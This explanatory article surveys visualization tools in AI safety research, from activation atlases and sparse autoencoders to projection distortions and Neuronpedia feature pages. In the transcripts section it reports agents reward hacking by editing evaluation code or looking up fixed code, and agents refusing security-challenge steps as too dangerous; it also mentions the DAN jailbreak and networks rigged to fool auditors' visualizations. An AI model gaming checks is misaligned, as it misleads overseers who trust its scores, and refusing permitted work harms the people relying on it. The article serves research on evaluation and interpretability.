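# Interactive visualization software in AI safety research

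## What the tools show and how to tell whether one changed a discovery

Interactive visualization software lets AI safety researchers zoom, filter and search through records of what a neural network computes or what an AI agent did. In an early case, described in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues guessed from a map of an image classifier's internal states that pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale would make the classifier label the image a great white shark, then confirmed it by testing.

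An accuracy score for that classifier would not have revealed the problem with baseballs. Safety researchers hope to find hidden faults of this kind in much larger systems, and they have built many visualization tools to look for them. It is harder to establish how much these tools contribute, because a striking picture can accompany a discovery that researchers could have made just as quickly with a spreadsheet.

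### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Because people don't choose the weights by hand, they don't know in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

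A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a particular input. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which is also a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer, often several hundred. A person reading this list can make almost no sense of it.

Examining neurons one at a time is of limited help because a single neuron in a language model tends to respond to many concepts, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which are far less informative than words to someone learning English. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space, in effect a fixed mixture of neurons, that researchers treat as representing one concept.

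A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions without anyone listing the concepts beforehand. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a code *z*, which has one entry for every feature in a dictionary usually much larger than the number of neurons. The code is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in the code and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂* of the original vector. Training leaves the first network alone and adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

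$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in the code, weighted by the constant λ. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

A made-up layer of three neurons shows the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the penalty on the code's entries. Suppose the layer's activation vector is (6.1, 11.0, 3.9), and the dictionary holds five features: "dog", with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0); "snow", with direction (0, 0.6, 0.8); and three more that each point along a single neuron. A code with 10 for "dog" and 5 for "snow" gives the reconstruction (6, 11, 4). The squared error is 0.02, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 1.5, so the loss is 1.52. The three single-neuron features could reproduce the vector exactly, but their entries add up to 21, so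 the penalty is 2.1. Training therefore favors the code with two features. That code also splits the second neuron's 11 into 8 from "dog" and 3 from "snow", which nobody could work out from that neuron's activation alone.

People add labels such as "dog" and "snow" to features after training, usually by reading the inputs on which a feature is most active or by asking a language model to read them. These labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) describes a feature that responded to Italian subjects but whose automatic label referred to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

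Researchers usually check such a label by intervening, which means changing an activation, a feature or an input and watching whether the output changes as expected. The pasted baseball was an intervention on an input. The AI company Anthropic intervened on a feature when it manipulated a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in a language model, and the resulting chatbot brought the bridge into its responses. This is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes about, but weaker evidence that the label covers everything the direction does.

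### Agents and transcripts

Other tools display a network's behavior instead of its internals. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that works autonomously toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code executor in a loop. An agent's transcript is the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's messages, each tool call and its result, and sometimes the model's written reasoning.

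Most agent transcripts in research come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading method. A run can include thousands of actions, but the benchmark usually reduces it to pass or fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which this result was misleading. Some agents engaged in reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the grading method instead of doing the task. Coding agents looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to repair, and other agents changed the evaluation code to report success.

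Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined transcripts from a simulated airline help desk and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

### Exploring, confirming and communicating

Researchers use displays of networks and agents to look for a hypothesis worth testing (exploring), to test it (confirming), and to show the result to other people (communicating). A display that suits one of these purposes can be poor evidence for another.

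Cartographers made these distinctions before AI researchers did. David DiBiase proposed in 1990 that graphics in the earth sciences pass through exploration, confirmation, synthesis and presentation, moving from a scientist's private thinking to a public audience. *Visualization in Modern Cartography* (MacEachren and Taylor, 1994) reproduces that sequence alongside MacEachren's own scheme, which places every use of a map on three scales: private or public, seeking unknowns or presenting knowns, and high or low interaction. Exploration is private, seeks unknowns and involves high interaction. An interactive map isn't necessarily used for exploration, because someone can click through an elaborate interface to retrieve a fact that its makers put there on purpose.

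Neel Nanda, who supervises research on the internals of neural networks, divides the work in nearly the same way. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda advises researchers to plot data in many ways and follow their curiosity while exploring. Once they have a hypothesis to test, Nanda advises them to be skeptical, consider alternative explanations and use strong baselines, which are simpler methods that a new one ought to beat. Dubois and colleagues give similar advice for transcripts. They suggest reading some by hand, including successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. They add that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence.

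One interface often does all three jobs. Carter and colleagues found their hypothesis in the map, then published the map as an interactive article. They mention that they cherry-picked some of the examples in its guided tour for brevity, which is reasonable there but would make a test unreliable. Shivam Raval, a researcher whom Davis (2025) interviewed for *Visualizing Interpretability*, valued interactive visualization for both forming and validating hypotheses. Using the same picture for both risks circular reasoning, because a picture that prompted a guess will usually look consistent with that guess the second time. A second look therefore adds little unless the researcher also changes something or brings in new data.

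### When software becomes infrastructure

A tool can also matter without producing any particular discovery, if many people come to use it in their work. Star and Ruhleder (1996) argue in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* that we should ask *when* something is infrastructure, because the answer depends on who is using it and for what. A cook, for example, uses running water as infrastructure, but a plumber works on the water system itself.

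They list eight properties of infrastructure, a few of which matter most for research software. Infrastructure is embedded in other arrangements, so people build on it without reassembling it for each task. It embodies standards, which let other tools connect to it. It grows on an installed base and inherits that base's limits, as when optical fiber follows old railroad lines. People learn it as they join the field, and they mostly stop noticing it until it breaks.

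Star and Ruhleder had a good reason to leave popularity off their list. They spent three years studying the Worm Community System, software for some 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny nematode in about 120 laboratories. Its developers consulted biologists closely, and most of the people interviewed said they liked it, but most had not signed on. Many used the general tools of the early Internet instead, and the system never became the field's central resource. Evaluations of new interfaces often collect praise from users, which in this case would have wrongly suggested that the system would succeed.

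AI research has some of the same pressures. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that researchers could label an ordinary classifier much as they label features, by looking at the text that activates it most. But they count the existing tools for labeling features as a practical advantage of sparse autoencoders, since platforms such as Neuronpedia, a website that displays individual features, already provide them. In this case, existing software affects which method a researcher chooses. Standards for transcripts are less settled. Kirgis and colleagues welcome the variety of tools and formats for now, but argue that reliable and reproducible analysis will require formats that work together.

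### Four questions for crediting a tool

Whether a tool changed a discovery is a separate matter from whether people like it or depend on it. Four questions help to decide:

1. Did the researchers lack the hypothesis before they looked?
2. Did something other than the display confirm it?
3. Would a plain search, a table or a statistic have found it as easily?
4. Did anyone act on it?

The reason to credit a tool with a discovery is strongest when the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, though real cases tend to be less clear.

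A researcher can lack a hypothesis even when the idea behind it is familiar. Peng and colleagues make this point about sparse autoencoders, which they recommend for discovering concepts that a researcher could not have specified in advance. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks on a headline. When the researcher can name the concept at the outset, for instance to detect it in a text, simpler methods have often done better than sparse autoencoders in the evaluations that Peng and colleagues review. It is hard to tell whether researchers lacked a hypothesis, because the evidence of what they expected is mostly their own later testimony. Carter and colleagues report that the map revealed image patches like the baseball before they knew to look for them, but there is no independent record to check this against.

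A case from Kantamneni and colleagues shows why researchers should check whether a simpler method would make the same discovery. They were examining a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, using a well-known collection of English sentences that people had labeled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences where the feature disagreed with the label did look ungrammatical, so they suspected that some labels were wrong. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote supported the suspicion by contradicting 25% of the labels. But they later found that logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, picked out the same kind of error, so the feature was not necessary for discovering the bad labels. The feature was still more accurate than the regression on the sentences whose labels the vote had overturned.

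By contrast, reading transcripts worked better than a keyword search for Dubois and colleagues, who wanted to know why a model had scored unexpectedly low on a set of computer security challenges. In low-scoring transcripts, they saw the agent decline important steps as too dangerous. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found only a few of the refusals because the models worded them in different ways. They did not compare using the viewer with reading the same transcripts as plain text, so their result does not show that the viewer was essential.

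Most displays show the results of a computation, so it is often unclear whether the display or the computation led to a discovery. For example, a researcher who finds something while using a page about a feature might have been helped by the page's design, or only by the sparse autoencoder that produced the feature. A fair test would compare the page with a plain table of the examples that activate the same feature most strongly.

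It is easier to verify whether researchers acted on a finding. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used automated analysis of agent logs and discovered that an agent that came with an official benchmark had tasks from the benchmark among the worked examples in its instructions. They removed that agent from their results. The case is better evidence for analyzing logs than for any way of displaying them.

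Published papers are least helpful for judging whether a simpler method would have led to the same discovery. The biologist Peter Medawar gave one reason in a 1964 radio talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* He accepted that papers could report their facts correctly but objected that they misrepresent the thinking that led to the work. A paper describes the approach that succeeded and seldom mentions the table that the researchers glanced at first. Researchers who have already found something in a map also have little reason to spend a week checking whether a sorted list would have shown it too.

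Evaluations of the tools rarely show whether one changed a discovery. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of research on visualization for machine learning, found only five papers, 9.6% of its sample, that compared their visual output with that of other leading techniques. Many others relied on case studies, and it was not always clear whether a tool's own authors had taken part in them. In the wider literature on explaining AI systems, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers and found that 128 included some form of human study.

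Without a comparison, readers can't tell whether a tool changed a discovery. It may have been essential even if the researchers never thought to test that. Making the comparison can change researchers' minds. Kantamneni and colleagues write that some of their early conclusions in favor of sparse autoencoders did not hold once they tried proper baselines.

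## Maps of a network's activations

An activation atlas is a zoomable map of one layer of a neural network. Each cell shows a synthetic image that represents a group of similar activation vectors, and cells with similar images usually lie close together. Carter and colleagues used activation atlases to find the baseball problem in 2019. Their network, InceptionV1, won an image recognition contest in 2014, so both the network and the finding are dated. Researchers have since made similar maps of language models, which have many of the same distortions.

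### Building an activation atlas

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "snorkel" and "grey whale". It is a convolutional network, so each layer applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of the image. A single photograph therefore produces hundreds of activation vectors in a layer, one for each patch.

Carter and colleagues, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million random training images through the network and kept one activation vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges. They then used UMAP, a projection method, to place the vectors on a plane with similar vectors near each other. A million dots would have been hard to interpret, so they divided the plane into a grid and averaged the original vectors within each cell.

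Feature visualization turns each average into a picture. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the network's activation vector *h* moves toward a chosen direction *v*. Researchers normally score the image by the dot product of *h* and *v*, but a long vector can score well on this measure even if it points well away from *v*. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

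$$(h \cdot v)\,\cos^n(h, v) = \frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n}$$

Suppose that *v* is (3, 4) and that two candidate images produce the activations (10, 0) and (3.6, 4.8). Both activations have a dot product of 30 with *v*. The first has a cosine of 0.6 with *v*, and the second has a cosine of 1 because it points in the same direction. With *n* at 2, the second image ranks higher, with a score of 30 against 10.8.

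Each cell also carries the name of the class it most supports. For one activation vector, the attribution to a class *c* is

$$h \cdot \nabla_h \,\text{logit}_c$$

where the logit is the network's raw score for the class. The gradient gives the rate at which that score rises as each neuron's activation rises. If a neuron has an activation of 3, and each extra unit would raise the "sandbar" score by 0.2, the neuron contributes 0.6. The cell's label comes from the average attribution of the vectors in it. In the last layer before the output, the scores really do depend linearly on the activations. In earlier layers the attribution is an approximation, and the labels can be fairly arbitrary because a texture alone rarely identifies an object.

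In the map of a middle layer, animal heads fill the top left corner. The areas below them show fur, then legs, bare ground, beaches and open water. Maps of successive layers show how concepts combine. Sand and water occupy separate areas in the middle layer but merge in a later one. Some areas contribute to several classes. For example, one cluster of windows supports "fireboat" but supports "streetcar" even more strongly.

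### Baseballs and steam locomotives

The full atlas is too crowded for studying a single class, so Carter and colleagues also made smaller maps of only the activations that contribute to a given class. To compare two classes, they plotted the difference between each activation's attributions to the two classes horizontally and used t-SNE, another projection method, to group similar activations vertically.

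When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the snorkel side showed clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The scuba side showed shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". They inferred that the network was using its locomotive detectors to identify air tanks.

The comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" revealed another detector that responded to two different things, the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. This overlap would explain the effect of the pasted baseball, which had to be small because a larger one changed the label to "baseball". In a third comparison, noodles shifted the classification from "frying pan" toward "wok", but less effectively. The noodle images had appeared nearer the center of the plot, where the difference in attribution is smaller,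 so their position also gave some indication of how strong the effect would be.

These were single photographs, so Carter and colleagues tested ten patches on 1,000 training images each. The patches changed the label to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. This rose to about 1 in 2 when they used the best corner and size for each image, although this gave each patch several attempts per image. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, because any patch might change the label by covering up the whale.

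They acknowledged that they had tested only one model and that many comparisons and icons led to no effective patch. Adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes to fool a classifier, work far more reliably. They also thought a different approach would probably be better for finding patches like theirs systematically.

The atlas does well on the first two of the four questions. The researchers say they did not have the hypothesis before they used the atlas, and they confirmed it without relying on the display, by pasting patches into photographs.

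A table might have worked as well. The important clue was an activation that favored "great white shark" over "grey whale" and also supported "baseball". A list of activations sorted by the difference in attribution between the two classes, with the other classes each one supports, would contain the same clue. The pictures probably made it easier to guess why the classes were connected, since they showed the stitching, but Carter and colleagues do not report trying a list.

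They built and tested the patches but do not describe fixing the classifier. They considered atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve their models, partly because it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

### What t-SNE and UMAP distort

A flat page cannot preserve all the distances between points that have hundreds of coordinates. t-SNE concentrates on keeping neighbors together. For each point *i*, it first calculates how strongly every other point *j* counts as a neighbor, using the distance *d* between them:

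$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm sets the width σ separately for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbors, which the user chooses through a setting called perplexity. It then averages the strengths in the two directions to get one value for each pair. Finally, it calculates similar values for the points on the page and moves those points until the two sets match as closely as it can make them.

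Because σ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, t-SNE evens out the sizes of clusters. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) projected two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they looked about the same size. Distances between clusters were also unreliable. In a test with three clusters, one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this spacing well when each cluster had 50 points, but with 200 points each, none of the settings they tried showed it well. At a perplexity of 2, even random noise seemed to form dramatic clusters.

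More surprisingly, t-SNE can also distort how separate the clusters are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds on the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance between points does not change which pictures t-SNE can produce.

To see why, suppose four points form two pairs, with a distance of 1 between partners and 3 between points from different pairs. The squared distances are 1 and 9. If 2σ² is 4, the strength from each point to its partner is 0.79, and the strengths to the other two points total 0.21.

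Adding 99 to every squared distance makes them 100 and 108. The distances become 10 and about 10.4, so the points in a pair are now only slightly closer to each other than to the other points. But the addition multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−99/4), which cancels out. The strengths are still 0.79 and 0.21, and t-SNE draws the same two pairs.

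The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, compares the average distance within a cluster with the average distance to the nearest other cluster. It falls from 0.67 to 0.04 in this example. A reader could not tell from the picture alone which set of points produced it.

This behavior can also be useful. Random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can bring out real clusters that the noise would otherwise obscure. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, show that sufficiently well-separated clusters do appear as clusters in the picture. However, a clear gap in the picture does not imply that the clusters are strongly separated in the original data.

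t-SNE is also a poor choice for finding unusual cases. Bergam and colleagues proved that it cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, whatever the data. They then projected records of 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the rest. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of them apart.

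UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the points so that linked points attract each other and other points repel each other. Coenen and Pearce say in *Understanding UMAP* that it is faster than t-SNE and better preserves the data's overall structure. It still has similar problems. When Bergam and colleagues gave UMAP a dataset of real cells and an altered version in which all the distances were nearly equal, it drew much the same clusters for both. Its results also depend on chance. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes UMAP runs with the same data and settings that produced different pictures.

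In an activation atlas, a gap between regions is weaker evidence that their activations differ than closeness between cells is that theirs are similar. The projection also affects the pictures, because each cell averages the vectors the projection has put there, and that average may not be close to any activation the network produces. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the original vectors instead, which would have reduced this problem, but they preferred the grid because its images were more interpretable and it let people zoom. These are good reasons to choose a display, but they don't make it more accurate.

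The size of the grid cells is also arbitrary, and large cells can hide important features by averaging them with others. The atlas covers only the activations in its sample, so it will miss any behavior that those images don't trigger. Each layer has its own layout, so the same feature can appear in unrelated places on two maps.

Carter and colleagues also point out that an atlas loses the compositional structure of activations. A network can combine its neurons in an enormous number of ways, but an atlas shows only a sample of the combinations that occurred, not which parts they share. It therefore helps little in predicting what an unfamiliar combination would do, which safety researchers often need to know.

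### Can feature visualizations be trusted?

An atlas with a perfect layout would still mislead if the images in its cells misrepresented the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations display almost anything.

Geirhos and colleagues' first method adds a small group of neurons, which they call a fooling circuit. In their example, one neuron normally responds to feathers and another to donuts. A small added classifier detects whether the network's input is a natural photograph or an image from the visualization process. The circuit passes on the feather neuron's activation for photographs and the donut neuron's for visualizations. The combined unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. When they did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1,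 the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second method needs no classifier. It adds units that stay inactive on natural images but respond to the unusually strong activations that visualization produces. Adding such units let them make all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

They also tested an unmodified InceptionV1, which contains no such trap. They generated an image for each class and measured whether it activated the same neurons as photographs of that class. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated cat differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

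Carter and colleagues had mapped this same network, but the test does not apply directly to their atlas. The test was done on images made for individual classes with the standard method, whereas the atlas shows averages of real activations, most of them from earlier layers, and uses a different objective. The result does not prove that the atlas's icons are wrong, but it is a reason to run the same kind of test on an atlas.

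Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such image can guarantee. Feature visualization looks for the input that maximizes a unit's activation. Even if a researcher knows exactly which inputs produce the maximum and minimum activations, and knows both values, there is in general always another network with the same extremes whose activations differ so much on other inputs that the researcher cannot predict both networks. No method is guaranteed to predict the activation on a new input better than guessing halfway between the extremes, or even to predict which extreme it will be closer to.

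The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't establish how often a typical visualization misleads people. Experiments with human users address part of that question. The manipulations are a more immediate concern for outside auditors, who may have to examine a network someone else prepared, than for researchers studying a network they trained themselves.

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, but not for confirming hypotheses about it. They advise combining it with other methods, such as looking at real images that activate the same unit, though researchers have found ways to manipulate those examples too. The baseball finding has this kind of additional support, because the patches changed the classifier's labels on real photographs. That result holds even if the icon of the stitching was misleading in some way.

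### Maps of features in language models

Synthetic photographs aren't useful in a map of a text model, so researchers have instead mapped the features that sparse autoencoders find, with a written explanation of each one. An autoencoder may find millions of features, and these maps are meant to give the overview that pages for single features don't provide.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) introduced Concept Explorer, a zoomable map of this kind, in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They demonstrated it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. For each feature, a second language model read the 16 passages that activated it most and wrote a short explanation. An embedding model then converted the explanations to vectors, giving similar vectors to explanations with similar meanings. A version of UMAP with several levels of detail arranged these vectors, so users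 can start with a few representative features and open the region around each one. Within a cluster of punctuation features, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a rare one for dashes and list markers.

The positions on this map therefore depend on the explanations, not directly on the network's activations. Two features can be neighbors because the second model described them in similar words, even if they have different effects on SmolLM2.

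At least part of one group on the map probably comes from the prompt, not from SmolLM2. The instructions to the second model marked each activating word with double angle brackets, and several of the resulting explanations mention those brackets as if they were part of the original text. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list bracket "placeholder markers" among the concepts that the map revealed. Checking the original passages without the added brackets would show whether the concept is real. Marcílio-Jr and Eler present only this one use case and do not compare the map with a text search, so it is also unclear whether searching for "dash" would have found the rare feature just as easily.

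Mapping the directions of the features avoids dependence on explanations, but the map can fail to show any structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for networks trained on data from single cells. UMAP produced shapeless clouds because the directions were almost perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of 0.0007. When nearly all the points are equally far apart, they have few meaningful neighbors to preserve. The paper instead uses a graph that links features that tend to be active together, so nearness on the page reflects shared activity rather than similar direction.

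*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also applies UMAP to feature directions, in models that detect suicidal thoughts in text. It compares maps of models with different training data but treats the maps as exploratory and qualitative.

### Maps of training

A projection can also show how a network changes as it learns. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) repeatedly mapped a small language model during training and found a structure they had not been looking for.

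Their model had only 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier parts of the text. Each dot on their maps represents a token, which is a word or a fragment of text, in a particular context. To position the dots, they used susceptibilities instead of activations. The susceptibility of a head *C* for a token *y* that follows a context *x* is

$$\chi_{xy}^{C} = -\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

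Here Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together as the network's weights vary slightly at random. The first, φ, is the change in the model's average loss when only that head's weights vary. The second is the loss on this token, ℓ, minus the average loss, *L*. If the variations that make the token harder to predict also tend to harm the model overall, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders the prediction. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, which UMAP reduces to a position on the map.

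Wang and colleagues mapped 260,000 tokens at several points in training. The map looks like a snake, and its body thickened as the model developed its induction circuit. This circuit is a known group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. For example, it predicts "cat" after "the" when "the cat" has appeared earlier. Because the map showed a change the researchers already understood, they looked for other large changes.

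The next most obvious pattern involved spaces and line breaks. Some of these tokens separated from the body during training and later rejoined it as a fin. Tokens in the fin follow a run of other spaces, and the run tends to get longer toward the fin's outer edge. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had developed a way to distinguish and count spaces, but could not explain how it worked.

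"Embryology of a Language Model" describes several precautions against artifacts. The researchers varied the number of neighbors that UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear in every version. They found a fin in all four models trained from different random starting points, although it separated from the body during training in only two. For a check that does not depend on the projection, they averaged the original susceptibilities of spaces, grouped by the number of spaces before them, and found that the averages changed as that number grew.

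Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, plotting the first three principal components of the same data. The fin was not visible in that plot, even though the three components account for 98.4% of the variance. A table of average susceptibilities by the number of preceding spaces would have shown the pattern, but only someone who had already thought of counting the spaces would have made one.

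In a follow-up paper, *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet tested the finding by replacing long runs of spaces in the training data with single spaces and training the model again. The tokens that had formed the fin spread out toward the snake's tail. One weakness of this test is that they drew the map using the original text, whose long runs of spaces were no longer in the training data.

Their second experiment is more convincing because it created a structure instead of destroying one. They replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the training data with runs of up to 50 brackets. They expected this to produce a fin for brackets, and a new fin grew out of the snake's head, with its tokens arranged by the number of brackets before them. The two experiments are good evidence that runs of repeated characters in the training data produce fins. They do not show how the model counts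 or whether a fin affects the model's behavior in any important way, and Wang and Murfet say that the link between susceptibilities and properties such as safety needs further study.

Researchers from the same group later looked for structures without relying on the map. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. They linked each token to its nearest neighbors in the original space, then searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group. They found 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication, for instance, are in different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis.

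About half of the clusters, 259, matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a related model. The clusters were also more cohesive than random groups when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities with larger models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They published a UMAP picture too, but they call its role "purely illustrative" and base no claims on it alone.

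## Browsers for single neurons and features

A feature browser gives each neuron or feature its own page of examples, statistics and tests, which help researchers work out what it responds to. By November 2026, Neuronpedia let people search more than 50 million features and other directions, in models ranging from the old GPT-2 Small to Google's Gemma 4.

### The parts of a feature page

Feature 124699 belongs to a sparse autoencoder for layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Its page on Neuronpedia has two automatically generated labels, "code" and one that refers to the "DAN" jailbreak, a prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character who can "do anything now" and ignore its rules. A safety researcher who saw only the "code" label would have had little reason to open the page.

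The software fills a page like this by running the model on a fixed collection of text and recording the feature's activation at every token. These collections vary in size and content. Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from a general text collection, or about 4.7 million tokens, for one feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from conversations with chatbots for a feature of the larger Gemma 3 27B. Jailbreak prompts are rare in general text, so a feature that responds to them could appear to respond to something else on a page built from general text.

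Top-activating examples take up most of the page. These are the passages in which the feature reached its highest activations, with the relevant words highlighted. They are usually the quickest way to guess what the feature represents, but they leave out its weaker activations.

A histogram shows how often the feature reaches each level of activation, but not which text activates it. The density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.076% for another feature of Gemma 2 2B, which would be about 3,600 activations in a sample of 4.7 million tokens.

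Two more lists show which output tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. The score of a token *t* is

$$s_t = u_t \cdot d$$

where *d* is the feature's direction and *u* is the vector that the model's output layer uses to score that token. On the same page, a semicolon scores 0.86 and a full stop 0.68, but a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark and a bracket scores −0.92. The feature may therefore help the model to end a statement that is not inside quotation marks or brackets. However, this calculation skips all the layers between the feature and the output. Those layers may use the feature for something else, so a feature with a meaningless list of tokens can still be important.

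A language model writes the automatic labels. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method gives the model the most activating tokens and 24 tokens of text around each peak. The *np_max-act-logits* method adds the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The "code" label came from *np_max-act*, and 24 tokens may be too few for the model to recognize a long jailbreak prompt. But a different model wrote the label about DAN, so the difference between the labels could also be due to the model.

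A vague label can keep people who search by topic from finding a feature. Neuronpedia labels another feature of the same Llama layer "how to", but two later labels for it, from newer models, describe requests for instructions on making explosives. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, a language model also gives some labels a score of up to 100. Many labels have no score, and Neuronpedia acknowledges on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that automatic labels are often wrong.

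Users can test a feature by typing their own text and seeing where it becomes active. Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, say Neuronpedia offers this because top examples are unreliable. The test covers only the sentences users think to try, and users who believe a feature's label will tend to write sentences that fit it.

They can also steer the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations while it writes:

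$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

When the strength α is large, the activations may be unlike any the model normally produces, so the effect on the output may differ from the feature's effect in ordinary use.

### Why top examples mislead

Suppose that a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a sample, and that someone has checked which of them come from jailbreak prompts. These numbers are made up:

| Activation | Tokens | Share from jailbreak prompts |
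|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 7,000 | 5% |
| 2 to 4 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 4 to 6 | 800 | 50% |
| 6 to 8 | 180 | 90% |
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 100% |

A page with the top 20 examples would show only jailbreaks, though just 13% of the tokens (1,332 of 10,000) come from jailbreak prompts. Weak activations may affect the model less, but weighting each token by its activation, using the midpoint of each range, raises the share to only 26%.

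Sampling from the whole range fixes this. Ten random examples from each row would show that the feature also responds to other things. To estimate the overall share, the researcher has to weight each row by its number of tokens, because a simple average of the five percentages would wrongly give 53%.

For *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) collected about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories. This let them estimate what kind of image was likely at each level of activation. Weightpedia, a newer project described in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), samples examples from several bands of effect size for individual weights in a small network. Its creators want to understand each weight well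 enough to write a short program that predicts when it matters, which is a much harder test than finding a label that fits the top examples.

Even a good sample of activations leaves out the cases where the feature should have been active but wasn't. If the feature in the table fails to activate on half of all jailbreak prompts, the page won't show it. Researchers need a separate collection of jailbreak prompts to find those cases.

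The choice of text can be just as misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset shared an obvious theme, so the neuron appeared to encode that concept, but its top sentences in another dataset shared a different, equally obvious theme.

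Bolukbasi and colleagues argued that the illusion arises mainly because each dataset contains only a narrow selection of all possible sentences and because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, even if the direction has no simple meaning. The illusion also occurred with mixtures of neurons, so looking for features instead of neurons does not automatically avoid it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing a hypothesis on several datasets.

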